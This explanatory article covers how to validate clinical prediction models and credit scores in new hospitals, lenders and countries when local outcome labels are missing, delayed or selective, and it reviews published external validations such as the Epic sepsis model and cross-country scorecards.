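# Validating medical and credit models where local outcome labels hardly exist

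## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A clinical prediction model uses what a hospital already knows about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some event later. A credit score does much the same for a loan applicant's chance of default. Many of the organisations that use such models did not build them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from a 2025 survey that 69% of US hospitals use predictive AI. Of these, 74% had models from their electronic records supplier, 68% had models from other outside developers, and 55% had some of their own.

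The validator has to decide whether a model can be used in a new place. That depends on whether its predictions come true among local people, which often nobody can yet tell. Checking a prediction requires an outcome label, the recorded truth for one person, such as a confirmed diagnosis or a default within 12 months. The developers had labels for the source population, the people whose data they used to build and first test the model. The target population, the people in the new place, may have hardly any. Even where labels exist, local checking is far from universal. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating healthcare AI, cites a figure that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models test their accuracy locally.

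### Two invented cases

A hospital buys a model that detects a disease. In the source population, 10% of patients had the disease, and the model flagged 80% of those who had it and 10% of those who did not. The new hospital sees 10,000 patients a year. Its doctors think about 2% have the disease, but they cannot be sure because few patients get the test that would confirm it.

A lender opening in a new market uses a default score built elsewhere. In the first year 10,000 people apply and the lender funds 3,000 of them. A loan is labeled repaid or defaulted only after 12 months, so loans made in the first month get their labels in month 13 and loans made in the last month get theirs in month 24. At the end of the first year, the lender therefore has 3,000 loans and practically no labels.

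### Why the labels are missing

Some labels are missing only because not enough time has passed. If a model predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years, a hospital that starts using it today has to wait five years for its first full set of outcomes. Credit labels arrive sooner, but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) still puts their delay at 12 to 36 months, compared with 30 to 180 days for fraud.

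Other labels arrive on time but contain too few of the events that matter. If 2% of the hospital's patients have the disease, confirming tests on 500 patients picked at random will find about ten cases, too few to tell a model that catches 80% of the sick from one that catches 60%. Similarly, a lender needs about 10,000 completed loans to collect 300 defaults if 3% of borrowers default, but only 750 if 40% do. Both rates are examples from *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit-default datasets. It updates its models as defaults accumulate, so it updates them far less often when few borrowers default.

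Selective labels are a different problem, because collecting more of them does not help. Doctors confirm narrowed heart arteries by angiography, an invasive X-ray examination, but send only some patients for it. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) point out in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that this choice rests partly on symptoms and blood tests that the model may never receive, so the patients with labels need not resemble the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. Medical statisticians have long called this verification bias. It also affects skin cancer data, because patients go for biopsy only if a first look at the skin raises suspicion, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) note in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Banks have the same problem, since they never see whether the people they turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention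 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about such decisions generally.

Finally, some outcomes never reach the validator. A patient goes home and is diagnosed at another hospital, and nobody links the two records. A lender sells its loans and the buyer sends back no repayment data. Or the event that would have tested the model never happens because someone acted on the model's advice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that an untreated group of patients could supply the missing comparison, but that ethical and regulatory limits may rule this out. Treatment can also keep an outcome from being observed when no model is involved. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine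 which patients' recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it uses experts' guesses.

These causes overlap in practice. The invented lender's labels are late and selective. Waiting will bring in the late labels, but it won't produce any for the 7,000 applicants who got no loan. The hospital's labels are rare and selective. It runs few confirming tests, probably on the patients who look most ill.

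### Measuring how good a model is

A model that returns a probability needs a threshold, the value above which it flags a patient or rejects an applicant. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about harm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a 10% threshold for an ovarian tumour model means accepting up to nine women who have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same decision.

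With a threshold in place, one can count. Take 10,000 patients from the hospital model's source population:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 8,100 of 9,000, or 0.90. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 800 of 1,700, or 47%. Doctors need this last figure when they see a flagged patient. It depends directly on how common the disease is because, unlike the other two, it is calculated from both sick and healthy people.

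Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk, and measuring it needs no threshold. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the people given a probability of 10%, about one in ten should have the outcome. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at very high risk would then get a probability too low to point to the surgery she needs.

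### External validation when outcomes exist

External validation means running the model, unchanged, on people whose data played no part in building it, and comparing its predictions with what happened. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, set out five steps:

1. Obtain a dataset that represents the target population and contains both the model's inputs and the outcome.
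2. Calculate the model's prediction for each person.
3. Compare predictions with outcomes, for calibration and discrimination.
4. Work out whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm at the thresholds that matter.
5. Report all of it.

Riley and colleagues' worked example is a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers used 2,188 patients, and the validation used 38,642 others, of whom 2,716 died. The AUC was 0.81, and the number of deaths was within about 1% of the number predicted. A plot of predicted against observed risk showed that the model overestimated deaths above a predicted risk of about 20%. With thousands of known outcomes to judge from, they conclude that the model could still be useful, because its predictions were very good between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to change a decision.

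Lenders follow a similar routine but favour the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two curves, one showing the share of good loans and the other the share of bad loans that fall at or below each score. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes an order for investigating a fall in KS. The validator first checks whether the fall exceeds chance variation, then reweights the older loans to match the current mix of products, then reweights them again to match the current applicants' characteristics. Any fall that remains points to a change in the model's relationship to default. The reweighting uses only inputs, but the calculation starts from the current KS, which can't be computed without knowing which current loans went bad.

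The invented hospital and lender therefore cannot get past step 2 of the routine. Either could chart 10,000 scores tomorrow, but would have no outcome labels to compare them with in step 3. A new credit business can sometimes borrow labels from other banks, as *Counter-Empirical Attacking based on Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Time-Relevant Scoring System* (2023) mentions, but these describe the other banks' customers. A good validation elsewhere is not enough either. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object to calling a model "validated" after one study, because performance varies between places and periods and no study can prove a model valid everywhere.

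### Four ways the new place can differ

Whether the source population's results carry over depends on what has changed. Write X for a person's inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X,Y) is then the frequency of each combination of the two, and one can split it in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y given X) = P(Y) P(X given Y)

The first split combines how common each kind of person is with that kind's risk of the outcome. The second combines how common the outcome is with the characteristics of people with and without it.

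| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | What tends to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-mix shift (covariate shift) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | AUC, sensitivity, specificity |
| Prevalence shift (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Calibration, positive predictive value |
| Relationship shift (concept shift) | P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | Calibration, often AUC as well |
| Measurement shift | How someone records X or Y | The people themselves | Calibration, often AUC as well |

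Prevalence shift is easiest to see in the hospital example. Suppose that sick patients there look like sick patients in the source population, and healthy patients look like healthy ones, but prevalence is 2% instead of 10%. Of 10,000 patients, 200 have the disease, and the model flags 160 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 healthy patients, or 10%. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but positive predictive value has dropped from 47% to 14% (160 of 1,140 flagged patients), and the predicted risks are now far too high.

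Case-mix shift does the reverse, changing a score's sensitivity, specificity and AUC while its predicted risks stay correct. Suppose a score sorts borrowers into two groups, with default risks of 5% and 30%, and the lender rejects the riskier group. If the groups are equal in size, 10,000 applicants include 1,750 future defaulters and the score identifies 1,500 of them, a sensitivity of 0.86. In another market, each group has the same default risk as before, but only one applicant in ten belongs to the riskier group. There, 10,000 applicants include 750 future defaulters and the score identifies 300, a sensitivity of 0.40. Specificity rises from 0.58 to 0.92, and the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.66.

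van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves both results in general form. The calibration result holds only for a model that was perfectly calibrated to begin with, and only if the new place brings no kind of person absent from the source data, a condition known as overlap. Van Amsterdam, who uses "case-mix" for both shifts, also offers a rule of thumb for telling which to expect. Models that forecast an effect from its causes, such as future heart disease from age and diabetes, should mostly meet changes in P(X). Models that infer a cause from its effects, such as a present disease from its symptoms, should mostly meet changes in P(Y).

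The evidence for the rule is suggestive but limited. Across 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance in AUC was about eight times as large for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of those validations concerned diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence in practice, whereas under idealized prevalence shift they stay constant. One reason is that a place with less disease may also see milder disease.

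Relationship shift means that people with the same inputs run a different risk. In medicine, the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* lists different local treatment and longer follow-up among the possible causes. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) names a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. If borrowers with a predicted default risk of 30% start defaulting at 45%, their predictions are too low. The AUC may not fall, provided the risky borrowers remain riskier than the safe ones.

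Measurement shift can look like any of the other kinds of shift. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) describes ordinary causes, such as one clinic weighing its patients while another asks them their weight, or a hospital replacing its glucose monitors with another manufacturer's. If the new monitors add the same amount to every reading, the predicted risks change but the ranking of patients does not. Random error changes the predicted risks and also makes the ranking less accurate. Outcome measurements can differ too. A lender that counts a loan as defaulted at 60 days overdue will record more defaults than one that waits until 90. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) adds that hospitals may file the same laboratory test under different codes, so a model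 that relies on the code fails to find the result.

Without labels, a validator can watch only P(X), which is a poor guide to which shift has occurred. If the hospital's 2% comes from a pure prevalence shift, the share of patients flagged by the model should fall from 17% to 11.4%, which the validator can check from the scores alone. But a change in case-mix could produce the same fall, and then the validator could no longer safely assume a sensitivity of 0.80. Relationship shift can be even harder to spot. If a recession raises every applicant's risk but the same sort of people keep applying, the distribution of the lender's scores will not change.

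## How clinical models have performed in new hospitals and countries

A validator without local outcomes can use external validations at other hospitals to judge how large a drop in performance to allow for and which of the originally reported figures is least likely to hold.

### Average falls in AUC

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) covers 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn staff when an intensive-care patient is about to get worse, for example by developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only 84 of the studies tested their models at another hospital, where the AUC was 0.037 lower on average. If a model's AUC falls by that much from 0.85, then in 100 pairs of one patient who will deteriorate and one who will not, it gives the wrong patient the higher risk in about 19 pairs instead of 15.

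Results varied widely around that average. About half of the models lost more than 0.05 in AUC, the worst lost 0.39, and about one in twenty gained more than 0.05. Rockenschaub and colleagues read a gain as a sign that the two hospitals had different kinds of patients. It does not mean that moving improved the model, because a change in case-mix can alter the AUC even if every predicted risk stays correct, as in the earlier example of the lender's two markets.

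Rockenschaub and colleagues had expected a larger fall, and they suspect that the AUC misses part of the loss in performance. They point to a 2019 contest in which teams built models to predict sepsis. At a new hospital, the AUC fell only mildly. The contest also used a utility score that depended on whether warnings came between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. On that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than making no predictions at all. A model can have a good AUC and still give staff too many alarms or give them too late.

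The average also comes from a narrow range of settings. Of the 84 validated studies, 70 used one or both of two public US datasets, MIMIC (records from a single hospital) and eICU, and 36 used no other data. A fall of 0.037 is therefore a fair guess for moving a model between American intensive-care units, but a much weaker one for moving it to another continent.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reviewed 47 intensive-care models and found external validation for 14. In outside data, one model's AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.66, another's fell from 0.90 to 0.89, and a third's rose from 0.94 to 0.95. A fourth had an AUC of 0.80 in its own data, 0.76 in one outside dataset and 0.68 in another, so a good result at one new hospital did not guarantee a good result at the next.

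### Reading the fall in scan-reading models

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for models that read CT or MRI scans and had both internal and external results. Only six studies qualified, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. An earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which they cite, was less encouraging. It found that 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more.

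Four of the six studies reported sensitivity and specificity in both places:

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, chest CT | 0.91 to 0.90 | 88% to 83% | 87% to 91% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 0.95 to 0.91 | 96% to 95% | 68% to 67% |
| Nasopharynx, MRI | 0.92 to 0.88 | 80% to 74% | 91% to 93% |
| Neck fracture, CT | Not given | 85% to 86% | 94% to 70% |

Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity, but the fracture model accounts for nearly all of that pattern. The Covid-19 and nasopharynx models instead missed more disease and raised fewer false alarms. This would happen if the new scans received slightly lower scores, making the old threshold stricter. Lowering the threshold would then recover much of the lost sensitivity.

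The fracture model has a worse problem because it found as many fractures as before but raised five times as many false alarms per healthy patient. Raising the threshold to restore the old specificity would make it miss more fractures. The researchers had moved it to older trauma patients, whose spines may look different on a scan. They tested it on 50 people with fractures and 50 without, so its 70% specificity has a margin of error from about 56% to 81%. Specificity did fall, but by an uncertain amount. If the invented hospital's model lost as much, its specificity would drop from 90% to 66%, and it would flag about 3,330 healthy patients a year instead of 980 while finding the same 160 sick ones.

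### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies many US hospitals with electronic records and prediction models that run inside the records system. It released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUC of 0.63.

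In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the alert threshold in Michigan. Since 6.6% of admissions involved sepsis, the alert caught roughly 840 of 2,540 cases and also went off for about 6,100 admissions without sepsis. The alert also performed poorly elsewhere. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

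Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. A model can score well by relying on that order, but the alert then gives the doctor no new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It used a more flexible type of model and let each hospital fine-tune it on the hospital's own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after the change. Both versions scored the same patients, with the old one running silently in the background. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four sites, and the new version did better at every one.

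| New version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The row of scores matters most to a hospital that plans to copy a threshold from elsewhere. Even after each site had fine-tuned the model, Michigan had to set its alert at 14 on a scale of 0 to 100 to catch the same share of sepsis cases that MetroHealth caught at 35. With MetroHealth's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

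Fine-tuning needs outcomes, and Epic recommends at least 35,000 past encounters for it. Wong and colleagues note that their results therefore don't show how the new version performs without fine-tuning, which is the invented hospital's situation. They also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, so the AUCs cover only the remaining patients.

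### Appendicitis in two German hospitals

Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, show more closely why a model gets worse. They had built models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis at a children's hospital in Regensburg, and tested them unchanged on 301 children in Düsseldorf. The best-balanced model, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave these AUCs:

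| What the model predicts | Regensburg | Düsseldorf | Düsseldorf, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the child has appendicitis | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Whether surgeons operate | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Whether the appendicitis is complicated | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Almost all the models' inputs differed between the hospitals. In Düsseldorf, family doctors tended to refer children once appendicitis was fairly clear, whereas Regensburg also admitted children with vague pain for observation. As a result, 76% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis and 81% had surgery, compared with 57% and 38% in Regensburg. The Düsseldorf children in the study were also younger, because general surgeons there treated patients aged 14 and over. Some of the Düsseldorf data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when families may have waited longer before coming in.

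The two hospitals' records also differed. The model relied most on whether the appendix was visible on ultrasound and how wide it was. Among children whose records noted visibility, staff could see the appendix in 65% in Regensburg and 24% in Düsseldorf. Staff at the two hospitals left different items blank, and Düsseldorf had no data on blood flow in the appendix. The program filled such gaps with estimates from similar patients.

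Marcinkevičs and colleagues then retrained the models on all the Regensburg data plus 80% of the Düsseldorf data, and tested them on the other 60 or so Düsseldorf children. The random forest's performance barely changed. The figures are rough with so few test children, but they suggest that the original model's parameters were not the main problem. The Düsseldorf records may have held less information, or the children referred there may have been harder to tell apart. In either case, local retraining would not bring the AUC back to 0.96.

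The 0.96 may itself overstate how well the model performed. For children who had no operation, the researchers decided afterwards who had had appendicitis, using a clinical score and the width of the appendix. The model also received both as inputs, which can make these diagnoses easier for it to predict than laboratory findings. The researchers' method determined the diagnosis for about six in ten Regensburg children but only two in ten in Düsseldorf, where most diagnoses came from tissue examined after surgery.

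### Pregnancy models in Nigeria and Ghana

The models that moved furthest from their original setting are in maternal care. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that sorts pregnant women by health risk using their age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose and temperature. Its developers trained it on Asian datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria.

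| | Source data | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity when specificity is 80% | 96% | 75% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency, so the predictions in Nigeria were off by about 23 percentage points on average. Many models in clinical use have an AUC below 0.865, so this model would have looked fit to use if judged only on how well it ranked patients. A doctor who took its percentages at face value would have been badly misled.

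The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose. Its AUC in this group was 0.58, and it flagged two thirds of the women who were not at high risk. The group had only about 127 women, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.73. Some drop in AUC was to be expected, because glucose does little to distinguish women who all have high readings. The false alarms are harder to excuse, since they would send many healthy women for extra care in understaffed clinics.

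The source data also made a large difference. Models built on one public collection kept an AUC of 0.92 in Nigeria, while those built on another fell to 0.82. Yesil reports that simple recalibration and plain logistic regression held up better than the more complex combination of models.

In Ghana, an older kind of prediction model lost nearly all its ability to rank patients by risk. *Predicting complications in hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* tested a published model on women in hospital with high blood pressure between 26 and 34 weeks of pregnancy. The model predicts the risk that a baby dies around the time of birth. Its AUC was 0.52, with a margin of error from 0.44 to 0.59, and the odds of death were about three times what it predicted. The calibration slope was 0.08, where 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in real risk, so a woman with a high prediction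 was hardly more likely to lose her baby than one with a low prediction. Scaling every prediction to match the local death rate would have corrected the average, but doctors still could not have used the model to tell which women were at higher risk. The researchers name differences in patients, treatment and data collection, and faults in how the model was built, as possible causes, but their test could not separate these.

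### Models that held up

Some models travel with little loss, including some from the same vendor as the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's reported AUCs with those that outside researchers found:

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Outside studies | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
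| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

Even the deterioration index, which matched its advertised figure on average, fell to 0.63 among 500 Covid-19 patients. The average is favorable to Epic, but a hospital cannot tell from it where in the range its own result will fall.

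Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports a stronger case, because staff used the model live. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had built a model, partly from doctors' and nurses' notes, that predicts delirium, a state of sudden confusion common in older inpatients. A second hospital in the same group, Mount Sinai Morningside, used it without retraining. The AUC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second, even though the second hospital's patients were older and its mix of surgery, ethnicity and dementia was different. The monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9% to 20%.

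However, about three in four flagged patients at Morningside did not have delirium, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. The alerts may also have biased the labels. If they influenced whom staff examined, staff were more likely to find delirium among flagged patients, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. The two hospitals also belong to one organisation, so their notes and routines are probably more alike than those of unrelated hospitals.

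The best results come from a model with an easier task. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model on notes from one Boston hospital and tested it on notes from another. The model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess reached an AUC of 0.968 at Massachusetts General, as good as the result from mixing both hospitals' data. The model trained at Massachusetts General reached 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess.

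Because the two directions used different test patients, the gap may exist only because Beth Israel's notes were harder to classify. The samples also differed, with Beth Israel's 1,400 notes coming from 428 patients and Massachusetts General's from 1,398. Good performance when a model moves from hospital A to hospital B therefore doesn't establish that it, or a similar model, will do equally well moving from B to A.

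The task also explains much of the success. The model detects whether a doctor has recorded heart failure in a patient's note, rather than forecasting the disease. Its most useful inputs were the phrase "congestive heart failure" and its abbreviation, and doctors in two Boston hospitals use the same words for the disease. Models that depend on test-ordering habits, on who gets referred or on how a sonographer fills in a form lack this consistency between hospitals.

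### What falls most

The evidence so far suggests that calibration and borrowed thresholds fail more often than ranking does, sometimes while the ranking is still good. The Nigerian test is the clearest example: the AUC stayed useful while the calibration error grew fivefold. Epic's second sepsis model ranked patients well at all four sites but needed very different thresholds.

At a threshold of 45, Epic's index of the risk of death flagged 63% of the patients with advanced cancer who died, with a specificity of 70%. At the same threshold, among 215,731 people aged 65 or over, it flagged 23% of those who died, with a specificity of 98%. The threshold flags many patients in a cancer clinic but few people in the general population, where most scores are low, so a hospital could not have predicted either set of figures from the other.

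Models rank patients much less accurately when the inputs lose their meaning or the new patients are hard to tell apart, as happened in Düsseldorf, in Ghana and in the worst of the sepsis hospitals. Poor ranking is more serious than poor calibration because a hospital that later collects some outcomes can correct a threshold or rescale the probabilities, but rescaling does not improve the ranking. The invented hospital should therefore distrust its model's predicted percentages and threshold from the outset, and treat an AUC close to the original as plausible only if its patients, tests and records resemble those of the source population.

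### How measures and publication colour the results

Some reported changes in performance would have appeared even if the model had stayed in the same hospital, because studies define the outcome differently. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for one model, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used. The gap between the highest and lowest is more than twice the average fall that Rockenschaub and colleagues found between hospitals. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could therefore get results that far apart even if their patients were the same.

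Measured performance also depends on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. Wong and colleagues first counted a case as detected if the model's score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. They then judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours. At Michigan, this change lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.75 and sensitivity from 60% to 25%, and staff would have had to check 69 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first model.

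Measures that depend on how common the disease is can also hide a fall in performance. For diagnosis in the appendicitis study, the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines positive predictive value with sensitivity, was 0.94 in Regensburg and 0.95 in Düsseldorf. But random guessing would have scored 0.43 in the Regensburg test and 0.76 in the Düsseldorf test, so the model's advantage over chance shrank from 0.51 to 0.19.

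Published studies probably make clinical models look better in some respects than they are in practice. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious sign that researchers had withheld bad results, but they warn that researchers who test a model elsewhere may have designed it to work in different hospitals. The 488 models that nobody tested at another hospital could therefore perform worse than the 84 that researchers did test. Patel and colleagues left out studies without an AUC, which may have removed some with poor results.

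One bias works in the opposite direction. When a study tried several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best on the original data. Part of that algorithm's lead is luck, so its score would tend to drop on any new data, even from the same hospital. Some of the 0.037 drop may therefore not be due to the change of hospital.

Most of the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled did not report calibration, so the view that it fails first rests on far fewer tests than the AUC figures do.

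## How lending models have performed with new borrowers, lenders and countries

Researchers have published much less on how lending models perform in new settings than on how clinical models do, mainly because lenders keep their data and scores private. In *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a study of credit scoring in Kenya, Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026) note that this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to examine how the models work. Researchers who get access often have a special connection to the lender. For *Cross-Organizational Transferability of Early Default Prediction Models in Indonesia's Motorcycle Leasing Industry*, Kristiawan, Destyanto and Bañez (2026) had the records of three firms because they develop and maintain the firms' software, and they are not allowed to share the data. Most of the results also leave out rejected applicants.

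### One scorecard for three countries

Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, in *Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, studied people who applied for the same retail card in 1998 and 1999 and were accepted: about 26,000 in Belgium, 82,000 in the Netherlands and 76,000 in Germany. A borrower counted as bad after falling at least two months behind, because the usual limit of three months left too few bad accounts to analyse.

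The researchers fitted one scorecard, a simple model that adds up weighted answers, to all three countries together. They then fitted a separate one for each country with the same 16 inputs, such as age, occupation and time at the current address. A further set of national scorecards could use everything else that each country recorded. The AUCs on accounts held back from training were:

| Scorecard | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
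|---|---|---|---|
| One for all three countries | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| National, same 16 inputs | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National, all local inputs | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Sharing one scorecard lowered AUC by at most 0.008. Omitting the extra local inputs lowered it more, by up to 0.050 in Germany, where the fullest model added 23 variables. Eight of these came from credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing and repayment records.

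Andreeva and colleagues explain the small loss partly by the flat-maximum effect, in which fairly large changes to the weights of a linear model barely affect its accuracy. Suppose a score adds two unrelated inputs on the same scale with equal weights. Doubling one weight gives a new score that has a 0.95 correlation with the old one, so most applicants keep roughly the same rank. Reversing the sign of one weight instead would cut the correlation to zero, so the explanation works only if each input raises risk everywhere or lowers it everywhere. This was true in the three countries, where married applicants were safer than single ones, homeowners were safer than tenants, and older applicants were safer than younger ones.

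The shared and national scorecards gave the same decision for 92% to 95% of applicants in each country. This overstates how similar they were, because each scorecard rejected only 11% to 14% of applicants at the threshold used. Of the Belgians whom the national scorecard rejected, the shared one would have given a card to about a third, and it would have rejected an equal number whom the national one accepted. Applicants whom only the national scorecard accepted were younger and more often lived with their parents or were self-employed.

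This was also a mild test of moving a model. The training data included defaults from all three countries, whereas the invented lender has none from its new market. The card was the same, and the countries are neighbours with similar economies. Andreeva and colleagues warn that the result might differ for less similar countries, such as Ireland and Italy. They also cite a 1997 study by Platts and Howe, in which a single European scorecard predicted less well than national ones, and the gap was larger when it was compared with scorecards built for one portfolio.

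A credit score can rank people well in another country and still correspond to different odds of default there. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, offers scores in more than 40 countries but does not calculate them all in the same way. It says default rates on credit cards range from under 3% in some markets to over 10% in others. At 3%, about 32 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and at 10%, nine do. FICO says that making a given score represent the same odds in every country would compress each country's scores into a narrower range and make them less useful. Countries also differ in which loans lenders report to the credit bureaus and in how the bureaus record loan enquiries. FICO has an interest in this argument because it sells the national versions, but the arithmetic about odds holds regardless.

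### From one lender to another

Kristiawan and colleagues trained models on 113,222 motorcycle leases from a firm in Batam, an Indonesian city, to predict which customers would default. They then applied the models unchanged to about 3,000 contracts from a second firm in Batam and about 1,000 from a firm in Jakarta. Finally they retrained the models with each firm's own data. The AUCs were:

| Type of model | First firm | Second Batam firm | After retraining | Jakarta firm | After retraining |
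|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.978 | 0.731 | 0.814 | 0.893 | 0.862 |
| Random forest | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.835 | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| LightGBM (successive decision trees) | 0.985 | 0.793 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.904 |

At the second Batam firm, the unchanged models identified between 32% and 57% of the defaulters, compared with 85% to 91% at the first. Kristiawan and colleagues attribute the drop to company policy, such as how long a firm tolerates late payment and what fines it charges. This is plausible because the models' main inputs are delays, payments and fines. If one firm fines customers for a delay that another overlooks, the same input means different things at the two firms.

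However, their conclusion that policy matters more than region is based on one other firm in each city, and they inferred the policy differences from which inputs mattered after retraining. The first firm and the Jakarta firm use the same database software, while the second Batam firm uses another, so differences in how the firms recorded payments may have contributed to the results.

The models use the first three instalments as inputs. This helps explain the very high AUC at the first firm, because some customers had already paid late by then. A lender could therefore use such a model to decide whom to contact early, but not whom to approve.

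Retraining recovered some of the lost performance at the second Batam firm. In Jakarta, where there were only about 200 defaults, two of the three models got worse after retraining. LightGBM's AUC rose, but at its threshold it no longer identified any defaulters. If the hypothetical lender spreads its 3,000 loans evenly over the year, it will have labels for only about 250 of them in month 13, far fewer than the 1,000 contracts that were too few in Jakarta.

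As with the appendicitis models, local data may not help if the new population is harder to rank. Panyagometh (2019), in *Impact of baseline population on credit score's predictive power*, wanted to know whether the general score of Thailand's National Credit Bureau would suit small banks that offer only a few kinds of loan. The score's formula is secret, so he built two stand-ins from the bureau's records, one using 16,692 people who had just taken out a mortgage and the other using 156,451 who had just taken out a personal loan.

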